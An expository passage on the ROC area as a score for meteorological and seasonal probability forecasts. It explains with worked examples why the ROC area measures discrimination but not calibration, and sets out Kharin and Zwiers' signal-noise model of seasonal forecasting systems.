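# The ROC score of probability forecasts, and whether it rewards calibration

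## Calibration, discrimination and the ROC curve

A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow or a 45 per cent chance that next summer will be among the warmest third of summers. Meteorologists commonly grade such forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, or ROC area (ROC stands for relative operating characteristic, or in other fields receiver operating characteristic). The area is 0.5 for forecasts that carry no information about the event and 1 for forecasts that perfectly separate the occasions when the event happened from those when it did not. The ROC area indicates very little about whether the stated percentages were right.

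Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Karl, each give a chance of rain for the same 200 days. Ruth gives a 70 per cent chance on 100 days, and rain falls on 70 of them. She gives 30 per cent on the other 100, and rain falls on 30. Karl sorts the days into the same two groups but says 95 per cent where Ruth says 70 and 5 per cent where she says 30. His forecasts are badly calibrated, since rain falls on 30 per cent of the days to which he gives a 5 per cent chance. But they separate the wetter days from the drier ones as well as Ruth's do, so both forecasters have the same ROC area, 0.7.

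### Seasonal forecasts

The ROC area is well established as an official score for seasonal forecasts, which deal in averages over about three months. Forecasting centres usually run a climate model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. They often use the share of runs that produce an event as its probability. If six runs out of nine give a warm summer, the forecast is 67 per cent. This share isn't necessarily the right probability, because all the runs have the same model's faults. If the runs agree with one another too often, the ensemble's forecasts are like Karl's.

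The events are usually three categories: below normal, near normal and above normal. Forecasters rank past seasons from coldest to warmest (or driest to wettest) and place two cut-offs so that a third of the seasons fall into each category. Somebody with no information would therefore give each category a probability of 33 per cent. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which sets the rules for grading such forecasts, treats each category as a yes-or-no event against the other two, so one set of seasonal forecasts has three ROC areas.

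### From warnings to a curve

To draw a ROC curve, one first turns the probabilities into warnings. Choose a threshold, say 40 per cent, and count every forecast at or above it as a warning. Each occasion then falls into one of four cells. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a website run by a WMO working group, has a made-up example with a year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
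|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No warning | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of events for which there was a warning, here 82 of 105, or 0.78. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which there was a warning, 38 of 260, or 0.15. It is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that proved false, 38 of 120, or 0.32. The abbreviation FAR adds to the confusion, since WMO uses it for the rate and JWGFVR for the ratio. The ROC curve uses only the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and both divide by a column total, the number of observed events or observed non-events.

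Each threshold gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold can only add warnings, so both rates rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from one to zero.

Six forecasts are enough to draw one. Let the forecasts before three events be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the forecasts before three non-events be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9 there are no warnings and the curve sits at the bottom left corner. Then the threshold comes down past one forecast at a time:

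| Threshold | New warning comes before | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | (no warnings yet) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | an event | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | an event | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | a non-event | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | an event | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | a non-event | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | a non-event | 1 | 1 |

The result is a staircase that goes up a third for each event and right a third for each non-event. Between false alarm rates of 0 and 1/3, the curve has a height of 2/3, which gives an area of 2/9. From 1/3 to 1 its height is 1, which adds 6/9. The ROC area is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. This area is the share of event and non-event pairs that the forecasts put in the right order. Of the nine pairs here, the only one in the wrong order is a non-event with a forecast of 0.5 and an event with a forecast of 0.4.

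If all three events had been given higher forecasts than all three non-events, the curve would have gone straight up to the top left corner and then across, for an area of 1. Forecasts with no information trigger warnings equally often before events and non-events, so their curve runs along the diagonal and the area is 0.5. Many centres quote a ROC skill score, which is twice the area minus one, so that "no skill" is at 0 instead of the more awkward 0.5. The six forecasts have a skill score of 7/9, or about 0.78. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) plots the skill score on its seasonal charts, and its *Relative Operating Characteristics (ROC)* gives the range as −1 to 1, with −1 for thoroughly misleading forecasts.

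Real records give smoother curves. In *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, the Australian meteorologist Ian Mason (1999) tabulated 364 morning forecasts of afternoon rain in Canberra between 1987 and 1995. Of those afternoons, 82 were wet and 282 were dry. A user who acted only on forecasts of 50 per cent or more would have had warning of 28 per cent of the wet afternoons and false alarms on 4 per cent of the dry ones. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the figures are 62 and 15 per cent, and with 10 per cent they are 93 and 51 per cent. Users can reasonably choose different thresholds, depending on how much harm a missed shower or a needless precaution would do them. The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds in one number, which is about 0.82 when Mason's points are joined by straight lines. For seasonal forecasts, the Met Office's guide to its skill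 maps, *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, treats 0.7 and above as relatively good and anything under 0.6 as little better than guesswork.

### Two ways to split the same record

The Canberra table also shows how often rain followed each forecast. When the forecast was exactly 30 per cent, it rained on 16 of 33 days, or 48 per cent. When it was 40 per cent, it rained on 12 of 24. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the forecasters' probabilities were too low in the middle of the range. The ROC curve does not show this, because it uses only shares of the wet afternoons and shares of the dry ones.

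Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, gave the two readings a common basis. Write f for the forecast probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. The joint distribution p(f, x) records how often each forecast value occurs together with each outcome. One can factor it in two ways. The first splits the record by forecast value (the upright bar means "given"):

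p(f, x) = p(x | f) × p(f)

This product combines how often the event followed each forecast value with how often the forecaster used that value. Murphy and Winkler named it the calibration-refinement factorisation. The other way is to split the record by outcome:

p(f, x) = p(f | x) × p(x)

Here the product combines the distribution of forecasts before events and the distribution before non-events with the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. They named this the likelihood-base rate factorisation. Both products contain the full joint distribution, but they make different aspects of it easy to see.

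Brown's survey of methods, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, links each quality of a forecast to one or more of these distributions. Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is the agreement between a stated probability f and how often the event follows it. Ruth's forecasts are calibrated because it rains on 70 of every 100 days for which she states 70 per cent. Karl states 95 per cent for the same days, so his forecasts are not calibrated.

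Resolution is also defined using the split by forecast value. It is the degree to which the observed frequency differs from one forecast value to another, regardless of the numbers stated. Ruth and Karl have equal resolution because, for both, rain fell on 70 per cent of the days in one group and 30 per cent in the other. Sharpness depends on p(f) alone and is the tendency of forecasts to lie near zero or one. Karl's forecasts are much sharper than Ruth's because he overstated what he knew, so sharpness is worth little without calibration.

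Discrimination, which comes from the split by outcome, is the degree to which the forecasts before events differ from those before non-events. Ruth and Karl each gave their higher forecast before 70 per cent of the wet days and 30 per cent of the dry ones, so they tie again. The ROC curve displays this quality directly. *The ROC Curve and the Area under It as Performance Measures* (Marzban, 2004) describes the hit rate as the share of forecasts before events that lie above the threshold, and the false alarm rate as the share of forecasts before non-events that lie above it.

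Resolution and discrimination tend to go together in practice, but calibration need not accompany either. Brown analysed probability forecasts of aircraft icing near several large US cities. Two experienced forecasters made both outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead and short-term forecasts 1 to 8 hours ahead. The short-term forecasts discriminated better, averaging 0.66 when icing occurred and 0.37 when it did not, against 0.59 and 0.45 for the outlooks. But they were worse calibrated. When the short-term forecast was 50 per cent, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time, while the outlooks stayed close to the observed frequencies. The short-term forecasts look better on the ROC diagram despite their poorer calibration.

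### The Brier score

For a single number that responds to both qualities, meteorologists generally turn to the score that Glenn Brier published in 1950. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome over N occasions:

BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower is better and zero is perfect. The six forecasts above score 0.147. A raw Brier score is hard to interpret, though, because a rare event makes a good one easy to get: a forecaster who says 1 per cent every day about something that almost never happens will do very well. The usual remedy is to compare it with BS_base, the score one would get by always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. That comparison is the Brier skill score:

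BSS = 1 − BS / BS_base

For the six forecasts the base rate is one half, BS_base is 0.25 and the skill score is about 0.41.

Ruth and Karl now come apart. Her Brier score is 0.21, for a skill score of 0.16. His is 0.2725, for a skill score of −0.09, which means that he would have done better to say 50 per cent every single day. His ROC skill score is still 0.4, the same as hers. (Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to divide the Brier score into a calibration part, a resolution part and a part that depends only on the base rate.)

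### Where the ROC came from

Mason traces the ROC curve to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, including how well observers could pick out signals on military radar screens. The theory also drew on statistical decision theory and on work on detecting electromagnetic signals in noise. It assumes that an observer weighs evidence, which tends to be stronger when a signal is present, and says "signal" when the evidence passes a threshold. An observer's record of hits and false alarms therefore depends on both the ability to tell signal from noise and the readiness to say yes. The ROC curve isolates the ability by covering every threshold. Calibration hardly comes up in this setting, because the observer reports whether a signal is present without stating a probability.

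According to Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, Ian Mason brought the ROC into meteorology in papers of 1980 and 1982, building on a 1973 review by the psychologist John Swets. Mason considered it an advantage that the ROC ignores calibration. He treated calibration as part of communicating with users, and thought the ROC could assess "pure forecasting skill" separately from that ability. Glahn thought the arrival of the ROC was perhaps second in importance only to Murphy and Winkler's paper in the literature on grading weather forecasts. But he considered its failure to consider calibration "a major deficiency" and thought meteorologists were giving discrimination too much weight.

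By 2005 the ROC was part of the core of WMO's standard for long-range forecasts. The 2007 version required ROC curves and areas together with reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequency against stated probability, but it required the diagrams only for very large regions such as the whole of the tropics. It used the ROC area to score probability forecasts at individual grid points, and centres draw their maps of skill from these scores. WMO acknowledged that the ROC's lack of information about reliability was a deficiency, but held that the ROC is frequently the more appropriate measure for long-range forecasts because reliability diagrams are sensitive to small samples, and each season adds only one case a year.

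## Why the ROC area depends only on the order of the forecasts

Ruth and Karl have the same ROC area because the area depends only on which occasions had higher forecasts than which others. As the six-forecast example showed, it is the share of event and non-event pairs in the right order. To allow for ties, let a pair score 1 if the event had the higher forecast, 0 if the non-event did, and ½ if the two forecasts were equal. The ROC area A is the average score:

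A = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(fᵢ, fⱼ)

Here i runs over the n₁ events, j runs over the n₀ non-events, and s is the score of the pair. So A is the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half.

This average equals the area under the ROC curve, which can be added up one non-event at a time. Each time the falling threshold passes a non-event, the curve moves right by 1/n₀, at a height equal to the share of events with higher forecasts than that non-event. The area of the strip under this step is therefore the number of correctly ordered pairs that include the non-event, divided by the total number of pairs. Adding the strips gives the share of all pairs that are correctly ordered. When an event and a non-event have the same forecast, the threshold passes both at once and the curve cuts diagonally across a small rectangle.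 Half of the rectangle lies under the curve, so the tied pair counts as ½.

Ruth's 100 wet days and 100 dry days make 10,000 pairs. In 4,900 of them the wet day had a forecast of 70 per cent and the dry day 30 per cent. In 900 the forecasts were the other way round, and the remaining 4,200 pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half, the ROC area is (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000, or 0.7. Karl's forecasts, with 95 and 5 in place of 70 and 30, give the same counts and so the same area. The ROC skill score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.4. Statisticians call this difference Somers' D (Gneiting and Walz, 2019, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*).

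### The Mann–Whitney statistic

The pairwise reading works with any ordered ratings, not only probabilities. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains it to radiologists using CT images of 109 patients with neurological problems. One reader had rated each image on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 diseased and 58 healthy patients make 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and 310 were ties. Counting each tie as half, the average score is 0.893. The area under the reader's ROC curve, with its points joined by straight lines, is also 0.893.

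The total score of all the pairs is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the ROC area, so A = U / (n₁n₀). Simon Mason and Graham (2002), in *Areas beneath the relative operating characteristics (ROC) and relative operating levels (ROL) curves*, set out this equivalence for weather and climate forecasts. (The Mason of the Canberra table is Ian Mason.) They noted that atmospheric scientists seldom tested whether a ROC area was statistically significant, and seemed largely unaware of the medical and psychological literature on how to do it.

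The test is easy to do by hand for the six forecasts of the previous section, where eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so U = 8. There are 20 ways to assign three events to six different forecast values, and two give a U of 8 or 9. Forecasts with no information would therefore do this well 10 per cent of the time, so an area of 0.89 from six forecasts is only weak evidence that they contain information.

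### Changing the numbers and keeping the order

Squaring the six forecasts changes those before events from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16, and those before non-events from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. The only pair in the wrong order is still the event that had 0.4 and the non-event that had 0.5, now at 0.16 and 0.25. The area is therefore still 8/9, although the Brier score has worsened from 0.147 to 0.204.

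The area A stays the same under any strictly increasing function g, meaning one for which a > b always implies g(a) > g(b). If we replace every forecast f by g(f), each event's forecast remains higher than, lower than or equal to each non-event's forecast, as it was before. Every s in the formula therefore keeps its value, and so does A. The whole curve is also unchanged, because warning when g(f) is at least g(t) gives warnings on exactly the same occasions as warning when f is at least t.

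*Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), which compares forecasts of extreme temperatures, notes that halving every probability leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The forecaster could then never give an event more than a 50 per cent chance.

Forecasts with a perfect ROC area can also lead to poor decisions. In *ROC Graphs*, Fawcett (2003) shows ten scores from a simple statistical classifier. The six positive cases all score above 0.999, and the four negative ones score 0.68, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.45, so the ROC area is 1. But anyone who treated the scores as probabilities and acted on every case above 50 per cent would have two false alarms among the four negative cases. Avoiding them takes a threshold of around 0.7 or higher, which can't be worked out from the area.

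Because of this invariance, forecasters can also use the ROC area to grade quantities that aren't probabilities. According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting, Vogel and Walz, 2019), ECMWF bases one of its supplementary headline scores on the ROC area of its extreme forecast index for wind speed. The invariance also means that if the area is low, no strictly increasing recalibration of the probabilities will raise it. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing and adjusting proxy estimates, concludes that the remedy is then new inputs or a different model.

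### Changing the base rate

The ROC area has a second invariance, which concerns how common the event is. Let F₁ be a forecast drawn at random from those before events, and F₀ one drawn from those before non-events. Then

A = P(F₁ > F₀) + ½ P(F₁ = F₀)

The right-hand side uses only the two conditional distributions, p(f | x = 1) and p(f | x = 0), so changing the base rate p(x) while keeping these distributions fixed does not change the area. It also leaves each point of the curve unchanged, since the hit rate depends only on the first distribution and the false alarm rate only on the second.

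Calibration, unlike the ROC area, depends on the base rate. Suppose that Ruth's dry days become ten times as numerous, with the same mix of forecasts as before (300 at 70 per cent and 700 at 30 per cent), while her wet days stay the same. Her ROC area is still 0.7. But rain now follows her 70 per cent forecasts on only 70 of 370 days, or 19 per cent, and her 30 per cent forecasts on 30 of 730, or 4 per cent. Her forecasts were perfectly calibrated and are now far too high. Her Brier skill score falls from 0.16 to −1.54, because always forecasting the new base rate of 9 per cent would do much better.

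That the distributions stay fixed is a strong condition. A drier place usually has not only more dry days but also different kinds of dry days, including many cloudless ones on which any forecaster would say 1 per cent. Adding such days raises the ROC area even if forecasters are no better on the difficult days. So the invariance does not make ROC areas from different climates directly comparable.

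Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the ROC curve, the base rate and the overall distribution of forecast values p(f) together determine the full joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. The curve with only one of the other two is not enough to determine it.

### Which calibration errors leave the area unchanged

A calibration error does not change the ROC area if it is a strictly increasing distortion of the forecasts. The most common calibration errors are of this kind. A constant bias adds the same amount to every forecast, overconfidence pushes forecasts too far towards zero and one, and underconfidence pulls them too close to the base rate. The table shows the effect of these and some other distortions on the six forecasts.

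| Distortion | Before events | Before non-events | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 8/9 |
| Add 0.1 to all | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 8/9 |
| Move all 20% further from 0.5 | 0.98, 0.62, 0.38 | 0.5, 0.26, 0.02 | 8/9 |
| Move all halfway to 0.5 | 0.7, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 8/9 |
| Reverse (1 − f) | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1/9 |
| Replace 0.6 by 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 6/9 |
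| Round to 0 or 1 (0.5 becomes 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 6/9 |
| Replace 0.4 and 0.5 by 0.45 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 | 8.5/9 |

Reversing the order of the forecasts turns an area of A into 1 − A. A user who noticed the reversal could recover the information by doing the opposite of what the forecasts suggest. Distortions that change only part of the order have smaller effects on the area. They can arise when a model's errors vary from place to place, so that the event follows a forecast of 60 per cent more often in one region than in another.

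Merging different values creates ties, which can raise or lower the area. Rounding the forecasts to yes or no removes correct distinctions and lowers the area to 6/9. Merging only 0.4 and 0.5 raises it, because those two forecasts were in the wrong order and a tie is worth half a point. Some recalibration methods merge values in this way, which produces a smoother, concave curve. A large enough constant bias can also create ties. For example, adding 0.4 to every forecast and capping the results at 1 would make 0.9 and 0.6 equal. Ties are common in seasonal forecasts too, because an ensemble of nine runs can produce only ten different probabilities.

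Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, described the ROC curve as insensitive to unconditional biases, which shift the forecasts as a whole, and conditional biases, which depend on the value of the forecast. This is a little too broad, since reversed forecasts have an extreme conditional bias that is plain from the curve. Kharin and Zwiers (2003), in *On the ROC Score of Probability Forecasts*, a study of seasonal climate forecasts, wrote more cautiously of insensitivity to "some types of forecast biases".

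Corrections to real forecasts rarely preserve their order exactly, but they may come close. Gneiting, Vogel and Walz report ROC areas for forecasts of rain within 24 hours in the western Sahel during the 2014 monsoon. The raw ECMWF ensemble has an area of 0.77. Two versions calibrated by different statistical methods have areas of 0.76 and 0.75, so calibration did not improve the ROC area.

### The highest attainable curve

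If order is all that counts, there should be a best order, and there is. It ranks occasions by the true probability of the event given everything the forecaster knows. Take a forecaster who knows only what the morning sky looked like on 200 days:

| Morning sky | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Broken cloud | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Clear | 20 | 60 | 25% |

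Suppose a user will accept false alarms on 10 of the 100 dry days. Warning on every overcast morning gives 10 false alarms and catches 50 wet days, while warning on a third of the mornings with broken cloud gives the same number of false alarms but catches only 10 wet days. The user should warn on overcast mornings first because they have five wet days for each dry one, compared with one for each dry day under broken cloud and one for every three dry days under clear skies. A user who accepts more false alarms should add the mornings with broken cloud next, and then the clear ones.

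The general argument is a lemma that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Let z stand for the forecaster's information. A warning for occasions of type z adds p(z | x = 1) to the hit rate and p(z | x = 0) to the false alarm rate. The gain per unit of cost is the likelihood ratio:

L(z) = p(z | x = 1) / p(z | x = 0)

Now take any rule that warns on some occasions with a low L and leaves out others with a higher L. Exchange some of the first for some of the second, in amounts that keep the false alarm rate the same, and the hit rate goes up. The best rule for any given false alarm rate therefore warns wherever L exceeds some cut-off (and on a random share of the occasions exactly at the cut-off, if necessary). By Bayes' theorem, L is related to the true conditional probability q(z) as follows, where π is the base rate:

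L(z) = ((1 − π) / π) × q(z) / (1 − q(z))

The right-hand side increases with q, so ranking by L gives the same order as ranking by q. In the example, this ranking gives an area of 0.76. Ranking broken cloud above overcast would reduce the area to 0.64.

This is a stronger result than having the largest area, because no other rule based on the same information can have even one point above the curve. Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005) emphasise this in *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, had used the lemma to find the best way of combining several cancer markers, and observed that it doesn't require anyone to say how bad each kind of error is. The result is about long-run frequencies, so a worse ranking can still do better by chance in a short record.

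A calibrated forecast that uses all the information equals q, so it reaches the highest curve, as does every strictly increasing distortion of q. Clémençon and Vayatis (2010), in *Overlaying Classifiers*, define the optimal scores as the set of all such distortions, including q itself. They also show that, for forecasts with continuous distributions, the shortfall from the best possible area is at most the average absolute difference between f and q, divided by π(1 − π). With a base rate of one half, probabilities that are off by 0.02 on average lower the area by at most 0.08. A small shortfall does not guarantee accurate probabilities, because a forecast can have the best possible area and still be very wrong about the probabilities.

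### Calibrated forecasts that do not discriminate

Calibration on its own guarantees very little about the area. A forecaster who ignored the sky and said 50 per cent on each of the 200 days would be perfectly calibrated, since it rained on half of them. But every pair would be a tie, so the ROC area would be 0.5. A seasonal forecaster who always gives each of the three categories 33 per cent is in the same position. Other forecasters could use part of the information:

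| Forecasts for overcast, broken cloud and clear | Calibrated? | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | yes | 0.50 |
| 67%, 67%, 25% | yes | 0.70 |
| 83%, 50%, 25% | yes | 0.76 |
| 99%, 50%, 1% | no | 0.76 |

The forecasts in the second row come from someone who doesn't distinguish overcast skies from broken cloud. They accurately reflect what that person knows, but have a lower ROC area than the overconfident forecasts in the last row.

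Real forecasts can also be better calibrated than others but discriminate worse. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four centres' forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day, using records from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated worst of the four. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts separated days with flares from days without them better than the Korean forecasts did, although their probabilities were the furthest from the observed frequencies. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts were the best on both counts.

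## Kharin and Zwiers' model of a seasonal forecasting system

A climate model may run too warm, produce runs that are too similar, respond too weakly to the ocean temperatures that make a season predictable, or have several of these errors at once. All of these errors distort the forecast probabilities, but they lower the ROC area only if they change how the forecasts rank.

Viatcheslav Kharin and Francis Zwiers examined the question in *On the ROC Score of Probability Forecasts* with a simple mathematical analogue of a seasonal forecasting system. They used the three equally likely categories, discussed some biases that do not affect the ROC area, and linked the area to potential predictability, the share of the observed quantity's variance due to a predictable signal. They illustrated their findings with hindcasts (forecasts made afterwards for past seasons) of the average temperature at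 the 700-hectopascal level, about three kilometres up. The hindcasts used 24 runs of the second-generation Canadian climate model for each season.

### Signal and noise

Write y for how far a season's temperature lies from its long-term average. The analogue splits it into two parts:

y = μ + ε

Here μ is the signal, the average outcome over all the ways the season could unfold from its starting conditions. The noise ε is the part that nobody can predict a season ahead, because it depends on how the weather happens to develop. The two are independent, both have normal distributions, and the noise has the same variance in every season. The potential predictability is then

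ρ² = var(μ) / var(y)

and ρ itself is the correlation between the signal and the outcome. If ρ is 0.5, the signal accounts for a quarter of the variance and the noise for the other three quarters.

In this scheme, every ensemble run for a given season has the same signal but its own noise, so the average of a very large ensemble gives the signal and the scatter of the runs gives the size of the noise. According to *A theoretical relationship between probabilistic relative operating characteristic skill and deterministic correlation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), Kharin and Zwiers assumed a perfect model, whose signal and noise match those of the real climate. The observed season is then statistically equivalent to another run, so the share of a large ensemble that falls in a category is a calibrated probability. Kharin and Zwiers showed numerically that, under this assumption, potential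 predictability determines the ROC area.

### Probabilities of a warm season

The above-normal category shows how this works. Measure temperatures in standard deviations of y, so that the warmest third of seasons starts 0.43 above the average. Let u be the standardised signal, which is μ divided by its own standard deviation. A season with standardised signal u has an expected temperature of ρu and a noise variance of 1 − ρ², so

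P(above normal | u) = Φ((ρu − 0.43) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v.

With ρ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. When the signal is average (u = 0), a season counts as warm only if the noise is at least 0.43, which has a probability of 0.31. This is slightly less than a third because an average signal makes both warm and cold seasons a little less likely. When the signal is one standard deviation above average, the expected temperature is 0.5, which is above the cut-off, and the probability of a warm season is 0.53. It is 0.14 when the signal is one standard deviation below average.

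These are the probabilities that a perfect model would give. The table shows them alongside those from models with various faults, for the same three signals.

| Forecasting model | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Noise halved | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Noise halved, cut-off taken from the model's own runs | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Half a standard deviation too warm | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
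| Signal halved, total variance correct | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Halving the noise makes warm seasons too rare in the model. Only 26 per cent of its runs exceed the observed cut-off, instead of 33 per cent, so two of the three probabilities in the second row are much too low. Taking the cut-off from the model's own runs, so that a third of them count as warm, removes this bias and leaves only overconfidence. The model with half the signal is underconfident, with forecasts that stay too close to a third.

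All five rows rise from left to right, and they would for any other signals, because each forecast has the form Φ(au + b), where a and b are constants and a is positive. Each faulty forecast is therefore a strictly increasing function of the perfect one, so by the previous section's proof all five models have the same ROC curve. With ρ = 0.5, the area under the curve is 0.73.

Yang and colleagues mention a study of El Niño forecasts by Stan and Kirtman (2008), who seemed surprised that a lack of spread among the ensemble runs had not reduced the ROC area. In the analogue, this result is expected.

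The equality is exact only for a very large ensemble, whose average contains no noise. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) gives the algebra for smaller ones. The average of N runs still contains 1/N of the noise variance, which weakens its correlation with the outcome. If the true correlation is 0.5, a perfect model has a correlation of 0.47 with 24 runs and 0.43 with nine. A nine-run model has a correlation of 0.48 with half the proper noise, but only 0.33 with twice the proper noise. Too little spread can therefore slightly improve a small ensemble's discrimination, even though it makes the probabilities poorly calibrated.

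### Errors that change the order

A model that runs too warm keeps the above-normal forecasts in order, but it can reorder the near-normal ones. With ρ = 0.5, the calibrated probabilities of a near-normal season are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.33 for signals of −1, 0 and 1. If the model is half a standard deviation too warm, the forecast probabilities are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.21 instead. The near-normal forecast is then highest for seasons with a signal of −1, although seasons with a signal of 0 are the most likely to turn out near normal.

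If the warm bias is large enough, the forecast probability of a near-normal season always falls as the signal rises. Near-normal seasons are no more common with cold signals than with equally strong warm ones, so ranking seasons by this probability does not separate near-normal seasons from the others, and the ROC area drops to 0.5. Seasonal forecasters can easily remove the bias by measuring each run against the model's own average instead of the observed one, and they commonly do so.

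Errors of spread leave the order of the forecasts unchanged only if they are the same in every season. Suppose again that ρ is 0.5. In one season the signal is average and the model has the right amount of noise, so it gives a 31 per cent chance of above-normal temperatures. In another the signal is half a standard deviation below average, and the true chance is 22 per cent. But if the model has twice the proper noise in that season, more of its runs exceed the cut-off and it gives a 35 per cent chance, which puts the two seasons in the wrong order. This can happen in any of the three categories, and no single recalibration curve can correct it, because the same forecast probability corresponds to different true chances in different seasons.

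Conversely, if the real climate is more uncertain in some seasons than in others, a model that captures the difference can rank seasons better than it could from the signal alone. Two seasons with average signals would then have different chances of being warm, and the one with more noise should get the higher forecast. The ROC area would depend on how well the model predicts the noise as well as on ρ. Yang and colleagues report that several studies have found constant noise to be a good approximation for seasonal averages of temperature and pressure, but they think it may be too simple for rainfall.

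### Without the perfect model

No climate model has exactly the right signal. A model may misplace the rainfall that an El Niño brings, for example, so that its predicted signal differs from the true one by more than a constant factor. In that case ρ no longer describes the forecasts, and their ROC area is a poorer measure of the predictability of the real climate.

Yang and colleagues therefore dropped the perfect-model assumption. They kept three others: the forecast distribution is normal, its variance is the same in every season, and the predicted signal and the observed outcome have a joint normal distribution. Let r be the correlation between these last two, and let u now be the standardised signal that the model predicts. The chance that the season is actually above normal is

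P(above normal | u) = Φ((ru − 0.43) / √(1 − r²))

This is the earlier formula with r in place of ρ. It describes the observed frequencies, whatever probabilities the model states.

Now issue a warning whenever the stated probability passes some threshold. The stated probability rises with u, so this is the same as warning whenever u exceeds some value t. The hit rate and false alarm rate are

H(t) = 3 ∫ P(above normal | u) φ(u) du

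F(t) = (3/2) ∫ [1 − P(above normal | u)] φ(u) du

with both integrals running from t to infinity and φ the standard normal density. The factors 3 and 3/2 come from dividing by the frequencies of events and non-events, which are 1/3 and 2/3.

These expressions contain only t and r. The model's noise and total variance affect which t corresponds to each probability threshold, but t still takes every value from plus infinity to minus infinity as the threshold falls from one to zero, so the same points appear on the curve. The ROC curve therefore depends only on r.

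For the outer categories, Yang and colleagues found that the ROC skill score roughly equals r. Evaluating the integrals for three correlations gives these values:

| Correlation r | ROC area, above or below normal | ROC skill score, above or below normal | ROC area, near normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The skill score is slightly lower than the correlation throughout, but the two are close enough that a reader can easily estimate one from the other. A map of ROC skill scores for warm seasons therefore looks almost the same as a map of the correlation between the ensemble average and the observed temperature.

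Under these assumptions, the ROC area gives no information beyond the correlation, which can be computed from the ensemble averages without using the stated probabilities. Yet centres often present the ROC area as a grade for probability forecasts.

The perfect model is the special case in which r equals ρ. If the real potential predictability is 25 per cent, ρ is 0.5. If the model's predicted signal has a correlation of only 0.8 with the true signal, and the model's errors are unrelated to the noise, r is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The ROC skill score is then about 0.37, compared with 0.47 for a perfect model, and recalibration would not close this gap. Potential predictability thus sets the best ROC curve that a forecaster who knows the true signal can attain, and r determines how close a given model comes to it.

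The value of r can also be negative, in which case the ROC curves for the outer categories fall below the diagonal, as they do for any reversed forecast. The near-normal curve is the same for r and −r, because a strong signal of either sign makes a near-normal season less likely. A model that consistently predicted cold seasons when warm ones occurred could therefore still have a respectable ROC area for near-normal seasons.

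### A test on five models

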